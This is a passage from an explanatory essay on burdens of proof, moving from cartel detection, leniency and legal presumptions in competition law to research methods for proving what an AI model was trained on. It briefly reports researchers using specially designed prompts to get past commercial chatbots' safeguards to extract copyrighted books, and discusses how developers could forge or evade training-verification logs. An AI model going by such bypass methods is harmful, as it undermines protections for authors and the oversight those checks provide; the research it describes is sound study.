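Authorities need these figures because the fine needed to deter a cartel depends on the chance of catching it. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), a study of Peru, notes that the competition commission there had been choosing detection probabilities without any apparent empirical basis. An authority sets fines too low to deter cartels if it overestimates its detection rate, and punishes too harshly if it underestimates it.

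Neither method would transfer easily to AI training. Copying a collection of books may take an afternoon, so there is no duration to measure. Large developers are also few, and authorities have caught too few of them twice to use the ecologists' method.

### What suspicious prices prove

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and both raise their prices by 5 cents on the same morning. The owners may have agreed to do it. But each can read the other's sign, and an owner who sees her rival's price go up may earn more by matching it than by undercutting it and starting a price war. Matching it is lawful if she decides to do so alone.

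The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct does not by itself prove a conspiracy. The European Court of Justice similarly held in its 1993 judgment on wood pulp producers that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

American courts therefore look for further facts, which lawyers call "plus factors". One example is a firm doing something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same, such as raising prices while its warehouses were full. Other examples are an unusually strong motive to conspire and phone calls between the firms' managers before each price rise. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), a claimant's evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

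A lawsuit over text messages shows how demanding this is. Customers accused four American mobile carriers of fixing prices. The carriers had changed their pricing structures together and then raised prices while their costs were falling. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Chicago found this suspicious enough to let the case continue. The customers then obtained the carriers' documents, including an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise "colusive". They still lost in 2015, because nothing suggested that the executive knew of an agreement or had been in touch with the other carriers.

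Claimants also need some evidence before they can seek more through discovery. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers alleged that regional companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ended the case before discovery because the complaint described little beyond parallel behaviour, which each company had its own reasons for. The majority worried about the cost of discovery. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the companies should at least have had to answer the accusation.

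The novelist's subplot is like the matching petrol prices, because a guilty developer and an innocent one could both produce it. An engineer's message recommending a pirate library would be a plus factor, but the novelist could probably get it only through discovery.

### Rewarding the first firm to confess

Competition authorities avoid part of this problem by rewarding a conspirator who reports the others. The US Department of Justice has had such a leniency policy since 1978. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first qualifying firm to report a cartel before an investigation begins. The European Commission adopted its own policy in 1996 and also reduces the fines of firms that come forward later with useful evidence.

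In 2016 the Commission fined several truck makers a total of about €2.9 billion for a cartel that had lasted 14 years. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion and paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

Leniency works by making conspirators distrust each other. Suppose two firms can each earn another 30 million from their cartel, and each faces a fine of 100 million if the authority finds out. If the chance of detection is 15 per cent and neither confesses, continuing is worth an expected 15 million to each firm. Now suppose one firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will confess. Its expected result from staying silent is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100, a loss of 8 million, so it does better to confess first, which leaves it with neither further profit nor a fine. On these numbers, confessing is the better choice whenever a firm puts the chance of the other confessing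 at just over 13 per cent or more.

A firm that confesses to a cartel in return for leniency usually also provides emails, diaries and witnesses. Leniency can therefore produce good evidence of a violation that left almost no trace outside the firms involved, and an authority that has such evidence doesn't need to reverse the burden of proof.

Offering immunity to whoever reports a violation works only if at least two parties have something to fear from each other. A developer that copies books on its own has no fellow conspirator, and neither does a student who uses a chatbot at home. The closest equivalents for a developer are its employees, its data suppliers and the companies that rent it computers. A supplier that knowingly sold pirated text might report its customer in return for immunity. An employee usually faces no fine, so the reward would have to be money, as it is for ship crews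 who report false oil record books.

### Presuming that a firm used what it heard

EU law prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate their behaviour without reaching a definite agreement. An authority must prove that the firms were in contact, that they then acted on the market, and that the contact influenced their actions. The influence is the hardest to prove, because a manager who hears a rival's planned price on Monday and sets her own on Tuesday can claim that she ignored what she heard.

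In *Commission v Anic* (1999), a case about producers of the plastic polypropylene, the Court of Justice presumed that firms which had coordinated with competitors and stayed active on the market took account of the information they had exchanged. A firm that denies this has to prove it. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court extended the presumption to a single meeting, at which five Dutch mobile operators had discussed cutting their payments to dealers.

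It is reasonable to presume that a manager who learns a rival's price will take it into account, because the manager can't choose to forget it and would be unwise to ignore it. The presumption also applies only after the competition authority has proved contact between the companies.

In *Eturas* (2016) the contact itself was in doubt. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. At 12:20 pm on 27 August 2009, the system's administrator sent a message through its internal mailbox announcing that discounts would be capped at 3 per cent from 2 pm that day. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The national competition authority found that 30 agencies, by not objecting, had taken part in an unlawful practice. It fined all of them except the one that had reported the scheme.

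Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, and some had sold nothing through the system at the time. The authority had established only that the administrator sent the message to at least two of them, according to the judgment text in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. The Lithuanian court asked whether it could presume that the agencies knew about the cap and had silently agreed to it.

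The Court of Justice held that a court could not infer that the agencies knew of the message just because it was sent. Willkie's *The court rules on the burden of proof* (2016) explains that such an inference would violate the presumption of innocence. A court could presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supported it, but the agencies had to be able to rebut that presumption without taking "excessive or unrealistic" steps. Eurojus' *The E-turas case* gives the Court's examples of rebuttal, such as proof that an agency never received the message or did not open that part of the system until later.

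If 40 per cent of agencies never opened such messages, a presumption based on sending alone would be wrong about four agencies in ten, and a small agency would find it hard to prove that nobody had opened a message in 2009. If the authority could also show that an agency logged in that afternoon and advertised a 3 per cent discount the next day, the presumption would rarely be wrong.

Once an agency knew about the cap, the older presumption applied. A&L Goodbody's *Competition Law in the Online Environment* notes that the Court repeated its presumption of a causal link between coordination and market conduct. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the scheme or reporting it. Because there had been no meeting at which to object, the Court also accepted other evidence, such as a clear objection to the administrator or discounts systematically above the cap.

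These cases offer a precedent for presuming that a developer trained on a pirated collection it had downloaded. Downloading the collection would correspond to attending the meeting, and continuing to train models to staying active on the market. *Eturas* suggests that an unsolicited offer from a data supplier would not be enough to raise the presumption, since the developer might have ignored it. The inference is somewhat weaker for a developer than for a manager, because the developer can delete the file before using it. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence if nobody required it to log the deletion.

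### Presuming that a proved cartel caused harm

A customer who sues a cartel for damages has to show what the price would have been without it, and no record of that price can exist. The EU's Damages Directive of 2014 therefore presumes that cartels cause harm, but allows the cartel's members to rebut this. The presumption doesn't cover the amount of harm, but national courts can estimate it if a precise figure is practically impossible or excessively difficult to establish.

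Suppose a haulage firm bought ten trucks for €110,000 each and claims that they would have cost €100,000 each without the cartel, an overcharge of €100,000 in total. The court starts by assuming that the firm paid something extra. The firm still has to support its figure for the total, and the judge may decide on €50,000 instead.

This presumption of harm has an unusually good factual basis. A 2009 study for the Commission by the consultancy Oxera found that 93 per cent of the cartels in its sample had led to an overcharge. On that figure, the presumption would be wrong in about one case in fourteen. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a developer has copied a novel when its chatbot can give details from it.

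The directive also bars national courts from ever ordering anyone to disclose a leniency statement, because firms would be less likely to confess if their customers could use the confession against them. Customers can still rely on the authority's decision, which the courts of the same country must accept as proof of the violation.

In *Volvo and DAF Trucks* (2022), the Court of Justice refused to apply the presumption of harm to a cartel that had ended before member states had to adopt the directive, because the presumption affected the firms' liability as well as court procedure. A presumption that a developer used a book would affect liability at least as much, so a European legislature would face the same objection if it tried to cover models trained years ago.

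### Mergers that look too large

Some presumptions in competition law depend only on size. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge into a bank with at least 30 per cent of the local market. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a merger that gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration is so likely to harm competition that a court must block it unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

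Merger cases are difficult because they concern the future, not because someone hid the evidence. The Court wanted to spare judges a vast economic inquiry into every merger. Market shares are imperfect evidence of what a merged bank will do, but both sides can measure them.

The federal appeals court in Washington set out how the presumption works in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990).

1. The government shows that the merger would lead to undue concentration in a particular market, and the court presumes that it would substantially lessen competition.
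2. The companies bring evidence that the market shares give a misleading picture. The stronger the government's case, the more they need.
3. If they succeed, the government has to bring further evidence of harm. It bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

The dispute involved two makers of underground drilling rigs that together made 76 per cent of US sales of such rigs in 1988. The companies still won, because the market was so small that a few sales could change market shares greatly, the buyers were sophisticated companies, and other manufacturers could enter. The government had argued that the companies should have to show clearly that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. The court rejected this requirement because it would have come close to shifting the burden of persuasion to them.

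### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts much more of the burden on the company. It imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three general conditions, and the European Commission presumes that it meets each one once it passes certain numerical thresholds.

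ByteDance, which owns TikTok, met the size thresholds in 2023 but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The EU's General Court, which hears such challenges first, dismissed its case. The table combines the thresholds set out by the General Court (2024) with the arguments summarised in the press release *Digital Markets Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024).

| Condition | Figures that trigger the presumption | ByteDance's argument | Why the General Court rejected it |
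|---|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion; service in three member states | Its value came mainly from China, and its EU turnover was low | Its value and its many EU users reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from them |
| Important gateway between businesses and users | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Many users also used other networks, and TikTok was smaller than Facebook or Instagram | It had quickly reached half their size, and young users spent more time on it |
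| Entrenched and durable position | The same user figures in each of three years | It was a challenger, and rivals had copied its main features successfully | It had kept growing despite the copies |

TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance did not dispute the figures, but argued that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission open a full investigation. The General Court required arguments that call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". It added that the Commission could not demand evidence that conclusively rebutted the presumption.

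This is heavier than a burden of production but lighter than a full burden of persuasion, because a company that meets it gets only an investigation. ByteDance has appealed, and at a hearing in May 2026, reported by Courthouse News, it argued that the lower court had in effect made it prove that TikTok was not dominant at all.

In October an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed in a non-binding opinion that the Court reject the parts of the appeal he had been asked to consider. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the adviser kept the high standard but held that the Commission must investigate whenever a company meets it.

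Schrepel criticises the standard for having no roots in competition law. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance case. In an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case, the authority bears the burden of proof and the company can bring new evidence in court. Under the DMA, as the adviser reads it, the company has to submit everything with its initial notification, which seriously disadvantages a company that discovers a relevant fact later. But the company holds most of the data about its own users and can see well in advance that it is nearing the size thresholds.

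Companies can succeed, as Microsoft did with its browser Edge. Edge passed the thresholds, but the Commission investigated and decided that it was not an important gateway. A rival, Opera, challenged that decision and lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the General Court accepted that relatively few people used Edge, that pre-installing it on Windows had not raised that number enough, and that Microsoft did not fully control the software on which it runs.

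The Commission must also show that the presumption applies. It had classified Facebook Marketplace as a service through which businesses reach consumers, using data from the previous three years. But Meta had limited the number of listings per user in July 2023, which removed the criterion the Commission used to identify businesses. The General Court annulled the designation because the Commission had not properly considered this change, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's June press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The annulment made little difference to Meta because the Commission had already withdrawn the designation a year earlier, as Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) points out.

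The Commission presumes that a company has an entrenched position if it has had high user numbers for three years. In the ByteDance judgment, the General Court reasoned that nobody could ever rebut this presumption if the number of years were the only permitted rebuttal, so a company must be able to bring other kinds of evidence. This reasoning is relevant to any law that uses a numerical threshold, and it would apply to the EU's AI Act, which uses a similar presumption for models trained with very large amounts of computation.

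### What changes when the sanction is a fine

The rules on proof are stricter when an authority accuses a company of breaking the law than when it designates one as a gatekeeper, a legal status that implies no wrongdoing. Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the EU enforces its competition rules, puts the burden of proving a violation on whoever alleges it. A company that claims an exemption, for instance because its agreement benefits consumers, has to prove that it qualifies.

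This division leaves legislatures some freedom in how they write a rule. If a law banned all training on copyrighted books except under licence, the authority would have to prove the training, and the developer could reasonably be asked to produce the licence. The novelist's dispute is about whether the training happened, which the authority would still have to prove.

The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, looks at what a penalty does and ignores its official label. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the Italian competition authority had fined a company €6 million for fixing the prices of diabetes tests. The Court treated the fine as criminal under the right to a fair trial because it was severe and meant to punish and deter. An administrative authority could still impose it, as long as a court could review every question of fact and law.

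The presumption of innocence doesn't rule out every reverse burden, even in criminal cases. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man collected a locked trunk containing 10 kilograms of cannabis at a Paris airport and took it through customs. He argued that he had expected a parcel of food, but French law presumed that anyone possessing smuggled goods was guilty of smuggling them. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. It found no violation, because the French courts had weighed the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically.

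In *Salabiaku*, the presumption of smuggling rested on the man's possession of the trunk. A presumption based only on his presence at the airport would have been much harder to defend, and *Eturas* rejected a similar one against the travel agencies.

An authority can't make up for a weak case by compelling the accused to confess. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to supply facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but may not ask questions that would force the company to admit a violation. A regulator with similar powers could demand a developer's download logs but could not make the developer answer "Did you unlawfully train on these books?"

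The power to demand documents can be very broad. In 2020 the Commission required Meta to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. An Advocate General has advised the Court of Justice to reject Meta's appeals, according to SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026). Where records exist, searches like this can make a reverse burden unnecessary.

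Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Italian financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider trading. The Court of Justice held that a regulator may not punish a person for staying silent when the answers could expose him to a criminal penalty or an administrative penalty that is criminal in nature. An engineer who could be fined personally might therefore refuse to answer questions that her employer would have to answer.

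American law draws a sharper line between criminal and civil penalties. In a criminal case, due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, as the Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970). The Court applied this rule to competition law in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Plasterboard manufacturers had telephoned each other to check prices, and the trial judge told the jury to presume they intended to fix prices if the calls had that effect. The Court held that a jury may infer intent from the evidence but that a judge may not require it to presume intent.

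A legislature has more freedom if the penalty is civil. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the presumption that later helped Andrew Ondecko, the miner with black lung disease, because there was a rational connection between ten years in the mines and the illness. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator had to report his own spill, and the government then used the report to fine him. The Court ruled that this didn't violate the right against self-incrimination because the fine was civil. American companies can't claim that right at all.

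### How far a regulator could presume that a developer broke the rules

If a European regulator wanted to fine a developer €10 million for training on pirated books, it would have to identify the fact it can prove before it presumes anything else.

If the enforcer can prove that a developer downloaded a collection containing the books and then trained a model, a rebuttable presumption that the developer used the books has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. *Anic* permits a similar inference, and *Salabiaku* suggests that such a presumption is acceptable if the court considers all the evidence and the developer has a realistic chance to answer it. An American prosecutor could present the same facts to a jury, and the jury might infer that the developer used the books, but the judge could not order the jury to draw that inference.

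A chatbot's knowledge of a subplot, or one positive membership inference test, is closer to the unread message in *Eturas*, so the regulator would need corroborating evidence. If it presumed use because the developer was large and secretive, it would have proved nothing about the violation, and a court would probably annul the fine.

A presumption that only a complete training log can rebut may require an "unrealistic" step from a developer that trained its model before anyone had to keep logs. The developer has a much weaker objection if the law already required the log. The regulator could then also fine it for the missing log, after proving only that the log was required and does not exist. Legislatures might be tempted to set that fine as high as the one for using pirated books, but a court could then suspect that the developer was really being punished for a violation nobody had proved.

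These limits protect developers mainly against punishment. If the novelist sued for an unpaid licence fee, the court would decide which private party should bear a loss, and a legislature could give her a stronger presumption than it could give the regulator. She might therefore win compensation on evidence too weak to support a fine.

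## Experiments on proving what a model was trained on

Whoever bears the burden of proof needs a way to meet it when they are in the right. An author who bears it would have to show from a finished model that the developer trained on her book, while a developer would have to show that it didn't. Researchers have tried to do both. Authors whose books were widely copied can now get very strong evidence from some models, but most other authors can't, and developers can prove little unless they kept records during training.

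### Testing whether a model has seen a text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probabilities of the texts in the training data, so a model tends to predict a passage slightly better if the developer trained it on that passage. Researchers using membership inference look for that difference to infer whether a passage was in the training data.

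1. The tester computes a score for the author's passage, usually based on how well the model predicts it.
2. She computes the same score for a comparison set of similar passages that the developer cannot have used.
3. She sets a threshold that few of the comparison passages exceed.
4. If the author's passage scores above the threshold, she concludes that the developer used it.

Suppose the novelist has 999 comparison passages and wants a false positive rate of 1 per cent. She sets the threshold at the tenth-highest comparison score. If the developer never used her passage, and it is like the other 999, it has a 1 per cent chance of scoring in the top ten of the 1,000. The calculation fails if her passage differs from the others in some way that affects the score.

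Researchers reported good results from early tests, but they compared older texts with texts published after a model's training ended, so a test could succeed by telling old writing from new. According to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that tests often did no better than random guessing once the two groups were properly matched. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick a book's exact wording from a list that included paraphrases. It detected suspect books with 72 per cent accuracy on models that reveal only their answers, but its 165 books also came from before and after the training cutoff, so the same doubt applies.

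Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argued that the right comparison is with the same model trained on everything except the novel, so better matching would not solve the problem. Outsiders can't train that model because they don't know the rest of the data and couldn't afford the computing. Without it, they argued, nobody can put a valid limit on the false positive rate.

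In their example, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, but on none of her books. The model will still predict sentences about Harry Potter better than the same sentences about Leo Osborne, because people have written so much about Harry Potter. A test comparing the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer used the books. The novelist's subplot has the same weakness, and so do the chatbot summaries that some authors have offered in lawsuits.

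A developer's expert might also be able to discredit the author's test by showing a jury just a few items it wrongly flagged. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests which correctly flag an item in the training data frequently also flag similar items that were not used in training.

In a laboratory, researchers can build the comparison that Zhang and colleagues wanted. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small language models on random halves of large collections of web text, so for every passage, some models had been trained on it and others hadn't. They measured success at identifying training passages by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

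For models of up to about a billion parameters trained in the usual way, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. It reached 0.744 for one small model trained on every text twice, compared with 0.620 when the same model was trained once on twice as much text. The researchers knew exactly how the models had been trained, which gave them advantages the novelist lacks.

If the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 and a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag about 18 per cent of used texts. Suppose developers used one in ten comparable novels, as in the earlier example. A positive result would then raise the probability that they used this one to about 0.29, slightly less than the 0.31 reached from the subplot alone.

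The novelist could test hundreds of passages and combine the results. This would strengthen a weak signal, but also any bias from reviews and fan sites, so the combined test might give a wrong answer with high statistical confidence.

### Getting the model to reproduce the text

An author has much better evidence if the model reproduces her work. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage if training led it to give that exact text an unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model until it produces the memorised passage.

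The passage has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They prompted it with the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the matches on training passages could be coincidence.

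At 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the rates fell to 0.74 per cent for passages used in training and 0.04 per cent for passages thought to be unused. The 0.04 per cent was a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. An exact match of that length is strong evidence of use, but more than 99 per cent of the passages that the developer had certainly used produced no match.

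This matters for lawsuits because prospective claimants have been looking for much weaker evidence. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes hearing from people who wanted to cite the study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That study reported that retrained commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. It counted any match of five consecutive words, such as "two cups on the table", across 100 attempts at every excerpt. For a typical book, this meant searching about 100 times as much generated text as the book contained.

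The prompts were also detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could have revealed some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were real extraction, but argues that the headline percentages are not valid evidence of memorisation. The study had no control books to show how high the percentages would be for a book the developer never used.

Cooper and colleagues used controls when they measured memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. For each book in the model's training data, they chose a control by the same author, published after training ended. They found the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage in the control, and counted a passage in the older book as memorised only if its probability was higher. They first removed quotations from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control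 for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had seen elsewhere.

By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorised effectively none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

Zhang and colleagues' objection to newer texts applies here too, and the method has no certified false positive rate. But the results don't depend on borderline cases. When the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher than the threshold, the first three figures fell only to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 per cent. Reviews and fan sites might explain a few quoted paragraphs, but they are very unlikely to explain half a novel.

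An author using a chatbot would see much less than this. Someone who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The higher figure comes from computing probabilities directly. This requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or at least to the probabilities it produces. A court could therefore help an author considerably by ordering the developer to give that access to her expert, even if the developer no longer had the training data.

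*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from one short prompt. The paper describes this as an existence proof, meaning that it shows such extraction is possible but not how often it works. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, put the match with the original text at 99.2 per cent. The same model produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word when given the novel's first sentence.

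The same procedure extracted nothing from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model wrote a different story in a similar style, though it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned. Kadrey would have been in the novelist's position, with a model that gave a detail from his book but could not reproduce its text, and in his case the developer had used the book.

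Failing to extract a work from a model does not show that the developer didn't train on it. It may not even show that the model hasn't memorised the work, because another prompt or method might extract it.

Repetition explains part of the difference between books. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which memorisation rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data, and in which removing duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. A bestseller that hundreds of websites quote or pirate is much more likely to be memorised than a novel that appears once.

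Results also vary by developer, by the version and size of a model, and by whether researchers test the bare model or a commercial chatbot that filters its answers. In tests that Lemley and Cooper cite, researchers extracted copyrighted books from four commercial chatbots, but needed specially designed prompts to get past the safeguards of two, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An author's chance of proving her case can therefore depend on how well the developer hides memorised text.

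### What an extracted passage establishes

A long extracted passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data and that the model's weights encode it, but it doesn't show where the developer got the text. A paragraph might come from a review, and the developer might have collected even a complete novel by accident, from a pirated copy on an ordinary website. One passage also doesn't show that the developer had the rest of the book.

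Whether the model itself counts as a "copy" of the work is a legal question. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics it had reproduced, while a London court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs used to train it. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of these disputes, though under the rule he and Cooper predict, developers would be liable for some works and not others.

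*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) is more sceptical of extraction. According to Lemley and Cooper, it argues that the result depends so much on the prompt and the tester's prior knowledge that it is poor evidence of what the model contains. They reply that a prompt affects whether memorised text appears in the output, but doesn't put the text into the model. Their reply is convincing for Harry Potter, where a few words produced 300 pages, but less so when the prompt is a detailed summary.

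A legal scholar's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), recommends requiring claimants to prove memorisation of a specific work by showing an infringing output. This makes sense if the claim is that the model contains a copy. But in Kadrey, this test would have failed to show that the developer trained on the work at all.

### Planting a marker in advance

An author can avoid having to find a fair comparison by adding something random to her work before anyone collects it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a developer later trains on the article, its model should assign that number a higher probability than other numbers the publisher could have chosen.

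There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the developer never used the article, the published number is equally likely to hold any place in the model's ranking of them, so its chance of being in the top 1,000 is one in a million. This false positive rate is valid even though the publisher knows nothing about the rest of the training data, provided that the number was truly random and nobody else copied it. The publisher should deposit the number with a third party beforehand, so that the developer can't accuse it of choosing a convenient one afterwards.

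A valid test can still miss most violations if the marker barely affects the model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented sentences, or traps, into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Existing methods could not have detected the books without these traps. With long traps repeated many times, the AUC reached 0.75, which is far from proof that any single book was in the training data.

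Developers routinely delete duplicated text, which would remove traps repeated word for word. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the wording slightly so that the traps survive. It acknowledges that the traps probably make the original harder to read and that a determined developer could look for them. A publisher can hide traps in a web page's code, where human readers won't see them, but a novelist whose book circulates as a pirated text file has to put them in the story itself.

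Another approach is to hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words. According to Zhang and colleagues, a tester can detect such a watermark with high confidence even if only 5 per cent of the training text carries it. For a commercial model, however, 5 per cent of the training text is an enormous amount, far more than one publisher's archive. The watermarking method used in *Leave No TRACE* (2025) biases a language model's choice of words as it writes, so novelists would have to let a chatbot rephrase their books, and few would agree to that.

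Markers can't help with anything already published, including the novelist's third novel.

### What a developer can show about its data

A developer that never trained its model on the novel can't prove that by questioning the model, because the example of *Sandman Slim* shows that the model might give the same answers even if it had been trained on the novel. The developer has to rely on its data and training records.

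A developer that kept its training data can search it. Developers already do something similar to remove duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search of all the data used in the main stage of a language model's training. The software first gives each document a short code calculated from its contents, so that identical documents have identical codes. To find near-copies, it groups documents that share many short runs of words, then counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one into another. A separate search finds test questions within much longer documents.

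A developer could search for a novel in the same way, and the extra cost should be modest if it already has the software. The Beam search allows some false positives, which would do little harm here because a person could read the matches. Missed copies are more worrying, because a search for similar wording might not find a translation, a close paraphrase or a scanned page.

The parties would also have to agree on what they were looking for. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unused text can overlap substantially with the training data, while a lightly reworded text can preserve the content without matching the original. Ten quotations from the novel would therefore not mean that the developer had the book, and the lack of an exact match would not rule out a reworded copy.

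The novelist has no reason to trust a search that the developer runs alone. An independent inspector could run it without showing her the rest of the data, and could compare the amount of data in storage with the amount in the training logs. But the inspector would still need evidence that these files, and no others, produced the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes records of where data came from, which show which datasets a developer could have used, from a proof of training, which shows which data it actually used.

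In proof-of-learning, an early method for proving what a model was trained on, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them. A verifier then repeats part of the training and checks whether the result matches. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to forge these records for less than the cost of honest training.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a statistical check that needs less computation. A model predicts a text unusually well for a short time after training on it, so a verifier can check whether each saved version shows fresh traces of the data the developer claims it had just used. But Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the check can't reliably detect extra data. A developer that trained on the novel as well as everything it declared would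 leave all the expected traces and would probably pass.

Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer first commits to its dataset and its model's weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and auditors can ask questions about the hidden data. In principle, they could ask whether any document contains a long passage from the novel.

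The difficulty is the time these proofs take. One system that Liu and Sharma discuss needs just under a second to prove a single update to a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update to a model with 10 billion parameters might take up to 1,000 seconds. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates would take about three years unless the developer ran many of the proofs at once.

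Proofs that require less computation may not show what a model was trained on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from audit proofs, which certify only some property of the training or its result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, calls its method a proof of training, but the developer proves only that its model achieves a stated score on a chosen set of texts. A regulator could not learn from this proof which books the developer used.

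Liu and Sharma designed a system to make complete records practical. During training, software records each update to the model in a log that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the data and fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The software also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. A verifier can then ask whether the developer used a particular text.

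The experiments tested a method of proving what a model was trained on, using models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the method made training take at most 19 per cent longer and use at most 11 per cent more memory. Those increases are small enough for a law to require the method, if the figures hold for commercial models that are many times larger.

The system has several gaps that matter for the novelist.

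- In the tests, the software repeated about 1 per cent of updates. If a developer falsified 500 updates, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping this check, but if it falsified only one, it would have a 99 per cent chance. A pirated library would spread across thousands of updates in a large training run, while a single novel might fit into one.
- The checks run on the developer's own machines, in a disguised program that Liu and Sharma assume it cannot copy or modify. A large company accused of fraud would have the skill and the motive to try.
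- The full set of checks requires the verifier to have the training data as well as the model. With only the model's weights, she can check for undeclared data but not confirm every claim about what the developer left out. A commercial developer usually keeps both secret, so a court would have to appoint someone to see them.
- The developer must run the software during training, and the log can't reveal what another model contributed. If the developer trained on text written by a chatbot that had itself memorised the novel, the log would truthfully show that it never used the book.

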